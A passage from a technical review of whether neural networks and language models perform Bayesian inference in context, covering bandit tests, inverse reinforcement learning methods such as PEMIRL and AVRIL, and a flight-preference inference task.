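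Raventós and colleagues kept M fixed and increased the number of episodes per task. They found a task-diversity threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). More training brought the network closer to the memorising predictor below the threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. A network above the threshold falls short of the standard in the optimality proof, because it isn't Bayes-optimal for its own training prior. It behaves like a Bayesian with a broader prior, which is usually what a designer would want. The threshold can't be used to set how many simulated people an assistant needs, because it rose with the number of inputs and the size of the network, and fell when large weights were penalised more heavily.

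Training time matters too. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behave like ridge regression and only later specialise in their training tasks. They attribute this pattern, known as transient generalisation, to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, in which a simpler solution with a higher loss gives way to a more complex one with a lower loss. Raventós and colleagues had measured when their smaller networks came closest to ridge regression. For up to about 1,000 tasks, the training time needed to reach that point grew in proportion to the number of tasks raised to the power 0.47, so doubling the number of tasks increased it by almost 40%. Two copies of the same network, stopped at different times, can therefore act on different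 priors even though they trained on the same simulated people.

### Recovering a belief from generated continuations

Different posteriors can produce the same predictions, so Aswadi and colleagues instead recover a network's posterior from its own long continuations, a method called predictive Monte Carlo. Their simplest example is a transformer trained on coin flips, with every bias equally likely. They give it 32 flips, 5 ones and 27 zeros, and generate many separate continuations by sampling from its predictions. The share of ones in each completed sequence serves as one sample of the coin's bias.

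The shares spread more widely when the network's predictions imply more uncertainty about the bias. In this example, they closely followed the exact posterior, which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. Starting from an empty sequence gives samples from the network's implicit prior, and these were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as the biases were in training. Agreement on both the prior and the posterior is better evidence of Bayesian updating than a single matching forecast.

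Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to regression, draws from urns of coloured balls, and sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one. They found both the task-diversity threshold and transient generalisation in the recovered posteriors. For the urns, the threshold was visible in the posteriors but not in the predictions at the sequence length they tested.

The method's results were less clear for regression on unfamiliar tasks. After training on eight tasks, the network's recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising predictor. The network's actual posterior may differ from both, or the method may not be valid in such cases. The method is valid only if the order of the generated observations stops mattering far enough into a continuation. An ideal network meets this condition, but nobody has verified it for a real transformer. Attempts on a large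 model for tabular data have been inconclusive because they need so many samples.

### How architecture affects the match

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, compared four architectures on tasks that make different demands on memory. In the elimination task, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner. After the network has seen some pairs, the exact prediction for a new symbol assigns equal probability to each remaining partner. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so a network cannot memorise them.

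In the tracking task, a hidden state jumps between five values according to known probabilities, and the network must track it from noisy symbols. Each sequence begins with those probabilities, so only the state is hidden. The recall task involves no uncertainty. The network sees a list of paired items and must later produce the partner of a given item.

For the first two tasks, the error is the difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and the entropy of the exact Bayesian prediction. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a choice between two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of one bit.

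| Architecture | Elimination (error in bits) | Tracking (error in bits) | Recall (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward network | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance level |

Mamba is a newer recurrent architecture in which the current input controls what the memory keeps. The LSTM did well only at elimination, where the hidden code stays fixed and the evidence accumulates. Mikulik and colleagues used only tasks of this kind, so their LSTMs' success doesn't show that an LSTM could follow a person whose goal changes halfway through an episode. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their results describe what each architecture achieved under their training procedure, and that more tuning might narrow the gaps.

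Two predictions can have the same entropy and still favour different outcomes, so the team also compared the full distributions using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance between the transformer's predictions and the exact answer averaged 0.027 for new symbols in the elimination task and 0.018 in the tracking task. This is very close to exact inference, although the paper calls it exact.

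The match with the exact Bayesian solution weakened gradually on sequences longer than those in training. A transformer trained on sequences of 20 tracking steps had an error of 0.000075 bits at 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50. A version trained without attention (the mechanism by which a transformer retrieves earlier inputs) in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at 20 steps and 1.79 bits at 50. Both versions would therefore appear Bayesian in a test limited to 20 steps.

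Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, partly explain when trained networks continue to match the exact solution on inputs longer than those in training. They studied Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method for predicting an unknown function from scattered measurements. They constructed transformer weights that compute the mean and variance of the exact forecast through repeated small corrections, one per layer, and proved that the error shrinks exponentially as layers are added. The networks they trained also became more accurate with depth. With more measurements than in training, networks stayed stable only if their attention was normalised, meaning that the total weight on past inputs does not grow with the number of inputs, and even then their error increased with the number of measurements. On Sacramento house prices,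 a trained transformer closely matched the exact method except in areas with no nearby houses in the data.

### Testing for posterior sampling

Most of these experiments concern prediction, but an assistant also has to act. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). During training, the DPT receives a record of actions and rewards from a task and must name the optimal action, which the designers know because they set up the task. An ideal DPT behaves like a perfect imitator of an expert who knows everything about the task.

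*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the behaviour of a decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) in three steps: the network implicitly forms a posterior over tasks, draws one task from it, and acts optimally for that task. This is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling in bandit problems. The proof that a DPT does this assumes unlimited training data and a sufficiently expressive network.

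Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether the proof's result holds for trained networks. They used small four-layer transformers and three kinds of bandit. In Gaussian bandits, each of five levers gives a reward that varies randomly around its own average. In Bernoulli bandits, each of five levers gives either a fixed reward or nothing. Linear bandits have ten levers, whose average rewards all depend on the same two hidden numbers. The researchers checked for violations of two properties that every posterior sampler must have.

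Sufficient-statistic invariance means that two histories with the same relevant summary must lead to the same action probabilities. For the Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, the summary is how often the player has pulled each lever and the total reward from each. Chen and colleagues altered histories without changing this summary, either by sorting the steps from lowest to highest reward or by replacing each lever's rewards with new ones that had the same total. They then checked whether the network's action probabilities shifted on average.

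The martingale property means that an agent cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction. In the kitchen, the probability that the person prefers coffee is 0.632 after one coffee choice. A second coffee choice, which has a probability of 0.579, would raise it to 0.873, and a tea choice would lower it to 0.300. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each choice, is still 0.632. If an agent's average belief moved after it imagined the next few choices, it would be treating imagined choices as evidence. The martingale property also holds for a posterior sampler's action probabilities.

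Testing this requires a network that generates imaginary rewards as well as actions. A DPT cannot generate rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best action and the reward that action earns. GDPT trains on records of Thompson sampling and predicts the next action and reward in each record.

Each test used 5,000 samples, and a p-value below 0.05 counted as a violation. The p-value is the probability of an average shift at least as large as the one observed if the true average shift were zero. All three networks failed every invariance test, in all three kinds of bandit and at every history length. The highest p-value for the original DPT was 0.0002, and many were below 10⁻³⁰⁰. DPT′ failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two.

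A network could score well and still fail in these ways. In the Gaussian bandits, GDPT lost about as little reward as Thompson sampling, but its action probabilities were measurably different. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the history could not affect their output, which made them pass the sorting test automatically. Both still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause of the failures.

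### How much the violations matter

A tiny p-value is strong evidence that a shift exists, but it does not measure the shift's size. Suppose that sorting the history changes the probability of some action by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 5,000 samples, the p-value would be about 10⁻¹², even though a change that small would have little practical effect. At the same sample size, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁰ would imply that the average shift is about half its standard deviation, and both could still be small.

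The altered histories are also unlike those in training. Rewards almost never climb steadily from lowest to highest over 500 steps by chance, and the replacement rewards in the Gaussian bandits were spread about twice as widely around each lever's average as real ones. An exact Bayesian that knew the rules of the bandit would ignore both changes, but a network with a very low training loss might not, because the loss hardly constrains its response to histories this rare. The invariance tests therefore show that these networks are not exact posterior samplers everywhere, but they are much weaker evidence about how the networks handle ordinary histories.

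They also assume that the network's implicit model has fixed payout rates. If the model allowed levers to change over time, the order of past rewards should affect the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues state this condition for DPT and argue that the variants satisfy it because of how they predict rewards. But the format of a reward prediction doesn't obviously guarantee fixed rates, since a network can output a bell curve for the next reward and still give recent rewards more weight.

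The martingale result for DPT′ has a more serious problem, because a DPT′ that had learned its targets perfectly could also fail. Suppose one lever always pays 0.5, and the other has a 30% chance of always paying 1 and otherwise always pays 0. DPT′ picks the uncertain lever 30% of the time and pairs that choice with a reward of 1, because it predicts what the lever earns when it is the best one. With that imaginary reward in its history, the probability that the uncertain lever is best rises to 100%. The other 70% of the time, it picks the safe lever, whose reward gives no information about the uncertain one, so the probability stays at 30%. The average is 51% instead of 30%. This is the self-delusion problem again, because the imaginary action draws on knowledge of the task and the network then treats it as an ordinary pull.

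GDPT avoids this problem because it learns to continue the records of a player who also did not know the task. Its failures are the better evidence, but they cover a limited set of situations because each combination of bandit and history length used only one starting history, with 5,000 continuations.

Posterior sampling differs from Bayes-optimal action. A posterior sampler never asks a question just to learn the answer, and a Bayes-optimal assistant should fail the martingale test on its actions. After the person chooses coffee once in the kitchen, the best action is to ask, so the probability of asking is 1. If the assistant then imagines watching one more choice, it would fetch coffee if the person chose coffee again and ask otherwise, so the average probability of asking falls to 0.42. Its actions violate the martingale property even though its belief about the person satisfies it.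 The failures found by Chen and colleagues therefore don't contradict the results of Mikulik and colleagues, who trained their bandit players on reward.

### Language models and coin flips

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) had earlier used the martingale property to test language models. It illustrates the property with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 results and then predicts whether the drug works. The invented results contain no new information, so on average they should not change the prediction. The order in which the model fills them in should not matter either, because the order of patients in a trial is arbitrary.

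Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old, on three artificial problems with known answers. The models' predictions stayed stable over short continuations but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way that Bayes' rule requires. The researchers conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian, but their results rule out only Bayesian inference that treats the order of the data as irrelevant. Order usually matters in ordinary text, so a model that had learned its training distribution perfectly might not ignore the order of a list of coin flips, as a trial statistician would.

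Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion with a simpler test in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They measured the probability that smaller open models assigned to heads after various prompts. Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling a model that the coin was biased had little effect unless the model had been trained to follow instructions, and those models still leaned towards heads. Showing the models example flips worked better. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

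To study the updates, the team showed the models 50 flips of a coin that landed on heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips of one that did so 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian counting did not fit the models' predictions well. A version that shrinks the old counts before adding each new flip fitted much better:

heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip is heads
tails count ← γ × tails count + 1 if the flip is tails

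With γ = 1, this is ordinary counting. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the best fit was γ = 0.88, which gives a flip from ten steps earlier 28% of the weight of the latest one. For the instruction-tuned version, it was 0.47, so that model relies mostly on the last two or three flips. Gupta and colleagues call the updates broadly Bayesian and blame most of the errors on poor priors, but a discount this steep discards most of the evidence about a coin that never changes. It makes more sense for a coin whose bias drifts, and the coin in this experiment did change halfway through. The discount also makes the models' predictions depend on the order of the flips, which is the kind of behaviour Falck and colleagues counted against them.

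## Networks trained to infer rewards from demonstrations

Exact answers take little compute for problems with coins and slot machines, but when the hidden quantity is a reward and the evidence is someone's behaviour, the exact answer usually requires planning under every candidate reward. Most researchers who have trained networks for this problem have therefore measured how well an agent performs afterwards, which is a much looser test than comparing the network's output with the true posterior.

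### Predicting behaviour without a reward

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called the ToMnet to predict what an unfamiliar agent will do next. A "character net" turns each of the agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. A second part summarises the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict the agent's behaviour.

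Their simplest experiment has an exact solution. The agents moved randomly on a small grid, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions (up, down, left, right and stay). The team drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how uneven they are. If an agent has taken an action n times in N observations, the exact probability that it takes that action next is

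(n + α) / (N + 5α)

With α = 0.01, most agents nearly always repeat one action, so seeing an action once raises its predicted probability from 0.20 to 0.96. With α = 3, agents vary their actions much more, and the same observation raises the probability only to 0.25. ToMnets trained on different populations closely followed the exact Bayes-optimal curve for each population.

The team then tested each ToMnet on populations it had not trained on. Its errors matched those of exact Bayesian inference with the training population as the prior. This is direct evidence that the training population acts as the prior, even when that prior is wrong. However, these agents had no goals, so the ToMnets were inferring habits rather than rewards.

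In the next experiments, the agents had goals. Each grid contained four objects, and each agent planned the best route to an object given its own rewards and a small penalty per move. The ToMnet did not receive the rewards as input. Even so, when the team limited the character net's output to two numbers, its outputs for agents with the same favourite object were close together.

The team then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for moving, so these agents usually took the nearest object. After seeing an agent make a long trip to an object, the ToMnet predicted that it would seek that object from anywhere on the grid. After seeing an agent take the nearest object, it predicted that the agent would generally do so again. An exact Bayesian would also learn less about preferences from the short trip, because an agent with a large movement penalty would usually take the nearest object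 whatever it preferred. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared these predictions only with the agents' behaviour, so the results don't show whether the ToMnet correctly weighed preference against movement penalty as explanations for the short trip.

Later systems applied the ToMnet design to other tasks. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes ToMnet+, which infers social networks from behaviour, and *ToMCAT* (2025) uses a ToMnet to model teammates. But a ToMnet does not provide a reward function, so an assistant cannot use it directly to plan on a person's behalf.

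### Learning a starting point for IRL

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do recover a reward function. Their human model is the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a whole course of action grows exponentially with its total reward. Their method, MandRIL, starts with a reward network with weights w₀ and adjusts them to fit a few demonstrations of a new task:

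w = w₀ − η ∇L(w₀)

L is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size. Meta-training chooses w₀ so that, after this adjustment, the network also assigns high probability to other demonstrations of the same task.

MandRIL gives one reward function with no measure of uncertainty. If L is quadratic in the weights, a few steps from w₀ give the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior centred on w₀. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a coarse approximation for deep networks. MandRIL also isn't amortized in the strict sense, because its weights change for every task and each step requires new planning.

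With five demonstrations in simulated houses, MandRIL's rewards led to success on 52% of tasks that involved carrying an object somewhere, compared with 42% for IRL trained from scratch. On pure navigation the figures were 91% and 88%. In a simpler grid world, IRL trained from scratch performed as well as MandRIL once it had 20 demonstrations.

The same grid-world comparison included two networks that took the demonstrations as inputs, as an amortized method would. They did well in the world where the demonstrations took place but badly after the team rearranged its objects. At that stage, building the IRL calculation into the method worked better than expecting a network to learn it.

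### PEMIRL step by step

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, made the amortized approach work for simulated robots. Their system, PEMIRL, summarises what is specific to a task in a context variable m, a short list of numbers. This variable plays the role of θ, although its numbers mean nothing until the reward network interprets them. PEMIRL has three networks:

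- an inference network q(m | τ), which reads one demonstration τ and outputs a distribution over m
- a reward network f(s, a, m), which scores action a in situation s for that context
- a policy π(a | s, m), which acts for that context

The training data is a mixed collection of demonstrations, with no labels to show which task each one came from. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw some demonstrations and infer a value of m for each.
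2. Run the policy with these values of m.
3. Adjust the inference network so that it recovers each m more reliably from the policy's behaviour.
4. Adjust the reward network so that the behaviour it favours reveals m more clearly.
5. Adjust the reward network again so that it better distinguishes the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour.
6. Train the policy to earn the reward f − log π, which includes a bonus for less predictable actions.

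Step 5 uses a classifier that gives the probability that an action came from a demonstrator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

The classifier can improve only by changing f, so f rises for actions that demonstrators take more often than the policy does. As the policy's behavior gets closer to the demonstrators', the two become harder to tell apart. Ideally, f becomes a reward that explains the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model.

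Steps 3 and 4 stop the reward network from ignoring m and learning a single average reward for everyone. They increase the mutual information between m and behaviour, which measures how much one reveals about the other. In practice, PEMIRL maximises the average of log q(m | τ) over behaviour generated with a known m. Suppose half of people are tea drinkers and half are coffee drinkers. With the best possible inference network, this average is −0.69 if both types behave identically, −0.50 if a single choice matches the person's type 80% of the time, and 0 if behaviour always reveals the type.

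Step 3 uses the ball-throwing method, with m in place of the angle and the policy's behaviour in place of the distance. The log-loss argument therefore applies, so the best possible inference network outputs the exact posterior over m. But this posterior assumes that people act like PEMIRL's policy, because that policy generates the training examples.

Step 4 can also make that model of people overstate how reliably they choose their favourite. Suppose each demonstration is one drink choice, and both types really choose their favourite 80% of the time. If the mutual-information term had the same weight as fitting the demonstrations, the best-scoring model would put this figure at about 95%, because more reliable people are easier to classify. With the weight of 0.1 that Yu and colleagues used, the figure would be about 82%. The distortion is smaller for longer demonstrations, because they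 already reveal the type.

### What PEMIRL achieved

The team tested PEMIRL on four simulated problems: moving a point around a barrier, making a four-legged "ant" walk forwards or backwards, sweeping an object to a target, and pushing a mug to a target. PEMIRL received one demonstration of each test task. Three of the problems had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks each. The ant problem had only two tasks in total, so the inference network had to extract just one bit of information.

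The reward network helped little when the surroundings stayed the same. In the barrier problem, PEMIRL's policy scored −7.4, slightly worse than the −6.7 of an imitation method with no reward function. An expert scored −5.2, and random actions scored −51.4.

The benefit appeared when the team moved the barrier to the other side. All the policies reused from training scored about −29 because they still headed for the old gap. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. With two of the ant's legs disabled, a new policy scored 153 against the expert's 331, while every alternative scored below zero. The reward network had represented the goal well enough for a new policy to find another way to reach it. In separate runs with the moved barrier, removing the mutual-information term lowered the score from −14.1 to −39.2.

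PEMIRL amortizes the inference but not the planning that follows. It processes the demonstration in one pass, but training the new policy took 5.4 million simulation steps for the barrier problem and 18 million for the ant. Training with the true reward took 4 million and 15 million.

These scores are also weak evidence of the posterior's quality. At test time, PEMIRL draws one value of m from the posterior and treats it as correct. A complete trip to a target leaves little doubt about where the target is, so a network whose uncertainty estimates were badly wrong could have scored just as well. Testing the posterior would require ambiguous demonstrations, such as a trip that stops halfway between two possible targets.

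*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) later combined this approach with policies built from reusable skills. The resulting system, MH-AIRL, outperformed PEMIRL on four longer robot tasks. But in those tests it received the context variable directly, so the results measure how well it acts once it is given the task.

### Extending PEMIRL to crowds

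*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended PEMIRL to large populations. A mean-field game simplifies a crowd by having each member respond to the share of the crowd in each state, instead of to every other member individually. In the extended system, PEMMFIRL, m is one of a few discrete types. The inference network gives the probability that a demonstration came from each type, and the system uses these probabilities to estimate how each type's crowd is distributed across states. The reward depends on the state, the action, the type and the crowd's distribution.

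In three simulated games about infection, malware and investment, PEMMFIRL's policies were closer to the experts' than those of two methods that assume everyone has the same reward. The researchers also applied PEMMFIRL to a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York, assuming two types of driver. In one setting, the drivers' average profit rose by 2.8% in simulation, while the number of passengers served fell by 0.4%. The researchers calculated profits using a learned function that depends on the inferred type, so the gain is weak evidence that real drivers have these two sets of preferences.

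### A distribution over rewards for one dataset

Approximate variational reward learning gives a more explicit account of uncertainty. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed their method, AVRIL, for cases such as medical records, where nobody can try out a policy on patients during training. One network takes a situation and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over its reward. A second network estimates Q, the long-term value of each action. For each recorded step, the two Q values imply a reward,

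Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)

where γ discounts later rewards and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. Training makes the recorded actions likely under Q, keeps the reward distribution close to its prior, and requires the implied rewards to be likely under that distribution. Both networks train together, which avoids solving a new planning problem for every candidate reward.

AVRIL amortizes inference over situations, so it can give a reward distribution for a situation not in the data. It does not amortize over demonstrators, so it must be retrained for each new one.

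AVRIL's distribution over rewards is also narrower than it should be. Bajgar and colleagues point out that AVRIL learns a single Q function, which corresponds to one policy, and ties the rewards to it. If two reward functions explain someone's choices equally well, the true posterior includes both, but AVRIL's distribution stays close to the rewards implied by its one Q function. Bajgar and colleagues' method avoids this by learning a distribution over Q functions. They judge its accuracy in small grid worlds, where a slower Markov chain method can sample from the true reward posterior. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applied AVRIL's approach to language models.

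### Reward models that read examples of preferences

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. An ordinary reward model applies the same standard to everyone once its training ends. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) describe one that adapts to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

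Given a new pair of answers, their variational in-context reward model (ICRM) outputs a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Here the number is z, the probability that the first answer is preferred. The network gives each answer a utility score and a confidence score. The difference between the utilities determines the mean of the distribution, and the confidence scores determine its concentration κ, where a higher κ means a narrower distribution. If the first answer is in fact the preferred one, the training loss is

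−E[log z] + (λ/N) KL(Beta ‖ uniform)

N is the number of examples, and λ is a constant that the designers choose. The first term favours correct predictions. The second pulls the distribution towards the uniform one, and this pull weakens as N grows.

ICRM's mean prediction changes with the examples it is given. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as an ordinary reward model's 70.2%. Its advantage was clearer when the examples reversed the usual standard and favoured harmful or dishonest answers. ICRM followed the reversed standard with up to 89% accuracy, which a fixed model cannot do.

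The width of the distribution is harder to interpret as uncertainty about the person. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single labelled pair, the loss is lowest at κ = 2 + N/λ. The same calculation gives the same κ when the labels for a pair disagree, so an ideally trained ICRM's concentration would depend only on the number of examples, N, and the designers' constant, λ. With λ = 0.1 and 16 examples, κ would be 162 whether or not the examples agreed. In the tea-and-coffee kitchen, an exact Bayesian would be almost certain of someone's preference after 16 coffee choices, but would be back at its prior after eight coffees and eight teas.

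Hong and colleagues also tested calibration by reversing some of the examples and checking whether ICRM chose the reversed answer at the same rate. With 64 examples, the two rates differed by an average of 7.6 percentage points. This shows that ICRM responds gradually to mixed evidence, but an exact Bayesian predictor could fail the test. If a random 30% of labels are reversed, the usual answer is still the better guess for every new pair, so the most accurate predictor would never choose the reversed one. Hong and colleagues describe the true posterior as intractable and do not compare ICRM with it.

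### Amortizing the model of the person

A network can also speed up Bayesian inference by replacing the slow part of the model of human behavior. In *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) study tasks such as throwing a beanbag at a target. A person judges the distance imperfectly, throws imperfectly, and may trade accuracy against effort. Working out the best throw for such a person is usually slow, and inference has to repeat the calculation for many candidate parameters.

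The team trained a network to output the best action for any set of parameters and any perceived distance. Its training loss is the cost that the simulated person is trying to minimise, so nobody has to compute the best actions beforehand. Training took ten minutes. With the network as its model of the person, a Markov chain method took about ten seconds to draw 20,000 samples from the posterior for a typical set of 60 trials.

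For some cost functions, a formula gives the best action, so inference with the network can be checked precisely against inference with the formula. Across 100 simulated people, the two methods recovered the people's parameters equally accurately. Their posteriors also matched when the unknowns included the cost of effort, which is a reward parameter with its sign reversed, even where behaviour could not fully separate that cost from the person's expectations about the target.

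This approach is slower than a single pass through an inference network, but it makes the assumptions easier to change. Designers can use a different prior over people without retraining, as long as the new parameters stay within the range the network has learned. PEMIRL builds the prior into the inference network's weights.

### What the optimality result implies for rewards

For a network trained on simulated demonstrations, the training rewards act as the prior and the simulated demonstrators act as the human model. Suppose the simulated people choose their favourite drink 80% of the time, but a real person does so only 60% of the time. With the kitchen's prior of 0.3 for coffee, the network assigns a probability of 0.873 to a coffee preference after two coffee choices, while the correct probability for this person is 0.491.

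| System | What it outputs | Comparison with exact inference |
|---|---|---|
| ToMnet | Predicted behaviour | Close match for random habits, none for goals |
| MandRIL | One reward function | None |
| PEMIRL | Distribution over contexts, from which it draws one reward | None |
| MH-AIRL | A policy | None |
| PEMMFIRL | Distribution over types, with a reward for each | None |
| AVRIL | Gaussian distribution over each situation's reward | Bajgar and colleagues argue that it is too narrow |
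| ICRM | Beta distribution over one preference | None |
| Amortized actors | Posterior samples of costs and other parameters | Close match where a formula exists |

The claim about the prior therefore rests on measurements of other hidden quantities, such as the ToMnet's random habits and the regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues. The close match for reward parameters comes from Straub and colleagues, but they used a Markov chain for the inference. None of these systems has been shown to match the exact reward posterior with a single pass through a network. The next section covers a flight-recommendation task for language models that does have an exact Bayesian solution.

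Even with the right prior and human model, a shared network can be less accurate than a calculation tailored to one demonstration. The amortization gap is this extra error:

gap = KL(q_network ‖ p) − min KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the exact posterior for one demonstration, q_network is the network's output, and the minimum is taken over every distribution q that the network's output format allows. In the tea-and-coffee kitchen, the output is a single probability, which can match the exact answer, so the minimum is zero and the whole error is amortization gap. If the output must be a bell curve but the demonstration fits two distant goals equally well, the output format causes some error that remains even when the curve is fitted to that demonstration alone.

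Researchers could measure the gap by taking the network's output for one demonstration, optimising it further for that demonstration alone, and recording the improvement. None of the reward-inference papers above reports this measurement. Mikulik and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues found small errors, which show that the gap can be tiny for coins and secret codes, where updating a belief takes little computation. A reward inferrer has to fit a planning problem into a single pass, so its gap could be much larger.

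PEMMFIRL's simulated games would be convenient for testing this, because they have few types and the team had already computed the expert policy for each one. Computing the exact posterior over types then requires only multiplying the probabilities of the observed steps under each type and rescaling.

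## Language models trained to infer a user's preferences

Choosing between airline flights is simple enough that a short program can compute the exact posterior over a traveller's reward. Researchers have used this task to train language models to infer preferences, and then examined the models' internal states.

### The flight task

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) created the original version as a game for pairs of people in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. One player, the user, received a secret reward function over eight features of a flight, such as airline and price, and described the flight they wanted in ordinary English. The other player, the assistant, saw three flights in each round and could pick one or ask for another description.

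Lin and colleagues used the wording of a user's request as evidence of the user's preferences. If the same flight is both the most expensive and the only one from JetBlue, a user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" reveals that the airline matters more to them than the price. A Bayesian model that used both the wording and the flight it referred to picked the best flight from new sets of three 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that used only the flight.

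In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) removed the descriptions and the option to ask. In their version, a language model plays the assistant for five rounds with a simulated user. Each round offers three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model recommends one, and the user either says it is correct or names the flight they prefer. The user never says which features they care about.

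The user's reward for a flight is θ·φ, where φ lists the flight's four features as numbers between 0 and 1. Each of the user's four weights in θ is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so a user with −1 for price strongly prefers cheap flights. This gives 625 combinations, or 624 possible users after removing the one who is indifferent to all four features. The user always chooses the flight with the highest reward and breaks ties at random.

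The exact solution, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, starts by giving all 624 possible users equal probability. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently. For example, if three flights differ only in price and the user takes the cheapest, it rules out the 250 users who prefer expensive flights. It then averages θ over the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores highest under that average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this rule maximizes expected reward.

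After each round, the team measured accuracy on 100 new sets of three flights, without giving feedback on them. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

### Learning from the answers or from a Bayesian

Without extra training, Google's Gemma 2 9B made the right recommendation 37% of the time after one round and after five, and thirty rounds did not help. It was still right only 38% of the time when it was given the Bayesian Assistant's posterior in words, so it had trouble using preferences as well as inferring them.

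Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models to reproduce a teacher's recommendations, using two kinds of teacher. The oracle has access to the user's preferences and always recommends the flight the user will choose. The Bayesian Assistant uses only the dialogue so far, so it is often wrong in the early rounds. For each teacher, the team generated ten five-round training dialogues per user, 6,240 in total.

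| Model | Untuned | Oracle-tuned | Bayes-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

These are accuracies after five rounds, when the Bayesian Assistant reached 81%. Models tuned either way kept improving as the dialogue went on, but those trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses did better than those trained on the correct answers. All 624 users appear in the training dialogues, so this test involves new flights but no new preferences.

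720 people played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. Their accuracy rose from 39% after one round to 47% after five. They did better than the small untuned models but worse than Llama 3 70B, the most accurate untuned model, which reached 58%. These language models are now several generations old.

Training on the wrong prior reduced the benefit but didn't remove it. The team repeated the Bayesian tuning with two other assistants, one whose prior about travellers matched Gemma's and one whose prior was the opposite. The resulting models reached 71% and 66%, compared with 76% with the uniform prior, which matched the simulated users.

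### Hotels, shopping and real travellers

The tuned models also did better than the untuned model on tasks they were not trained on. In a version with hotels, which differ in price, rating, amenities and distance to downtown, Gemma's accuracy was 37% untuned, 53% oracle-tuned and 66% Bayes-tuned. In a shopping task with real product descriptions, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. A Gemma model trained directly on shopping dialogues reached 84%.

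The hotel task has the same mathematical structure as the flight task, so it differed mainly in vocabulary. The shopping task is a stronger test because its users want attributes like "machine washable" or "size XL", and nobody has written an exact Bayesian solution for it. But it keeps the format of the flight dialogues, in which the model picks one of three options and the user then confirms or corrects the choice.

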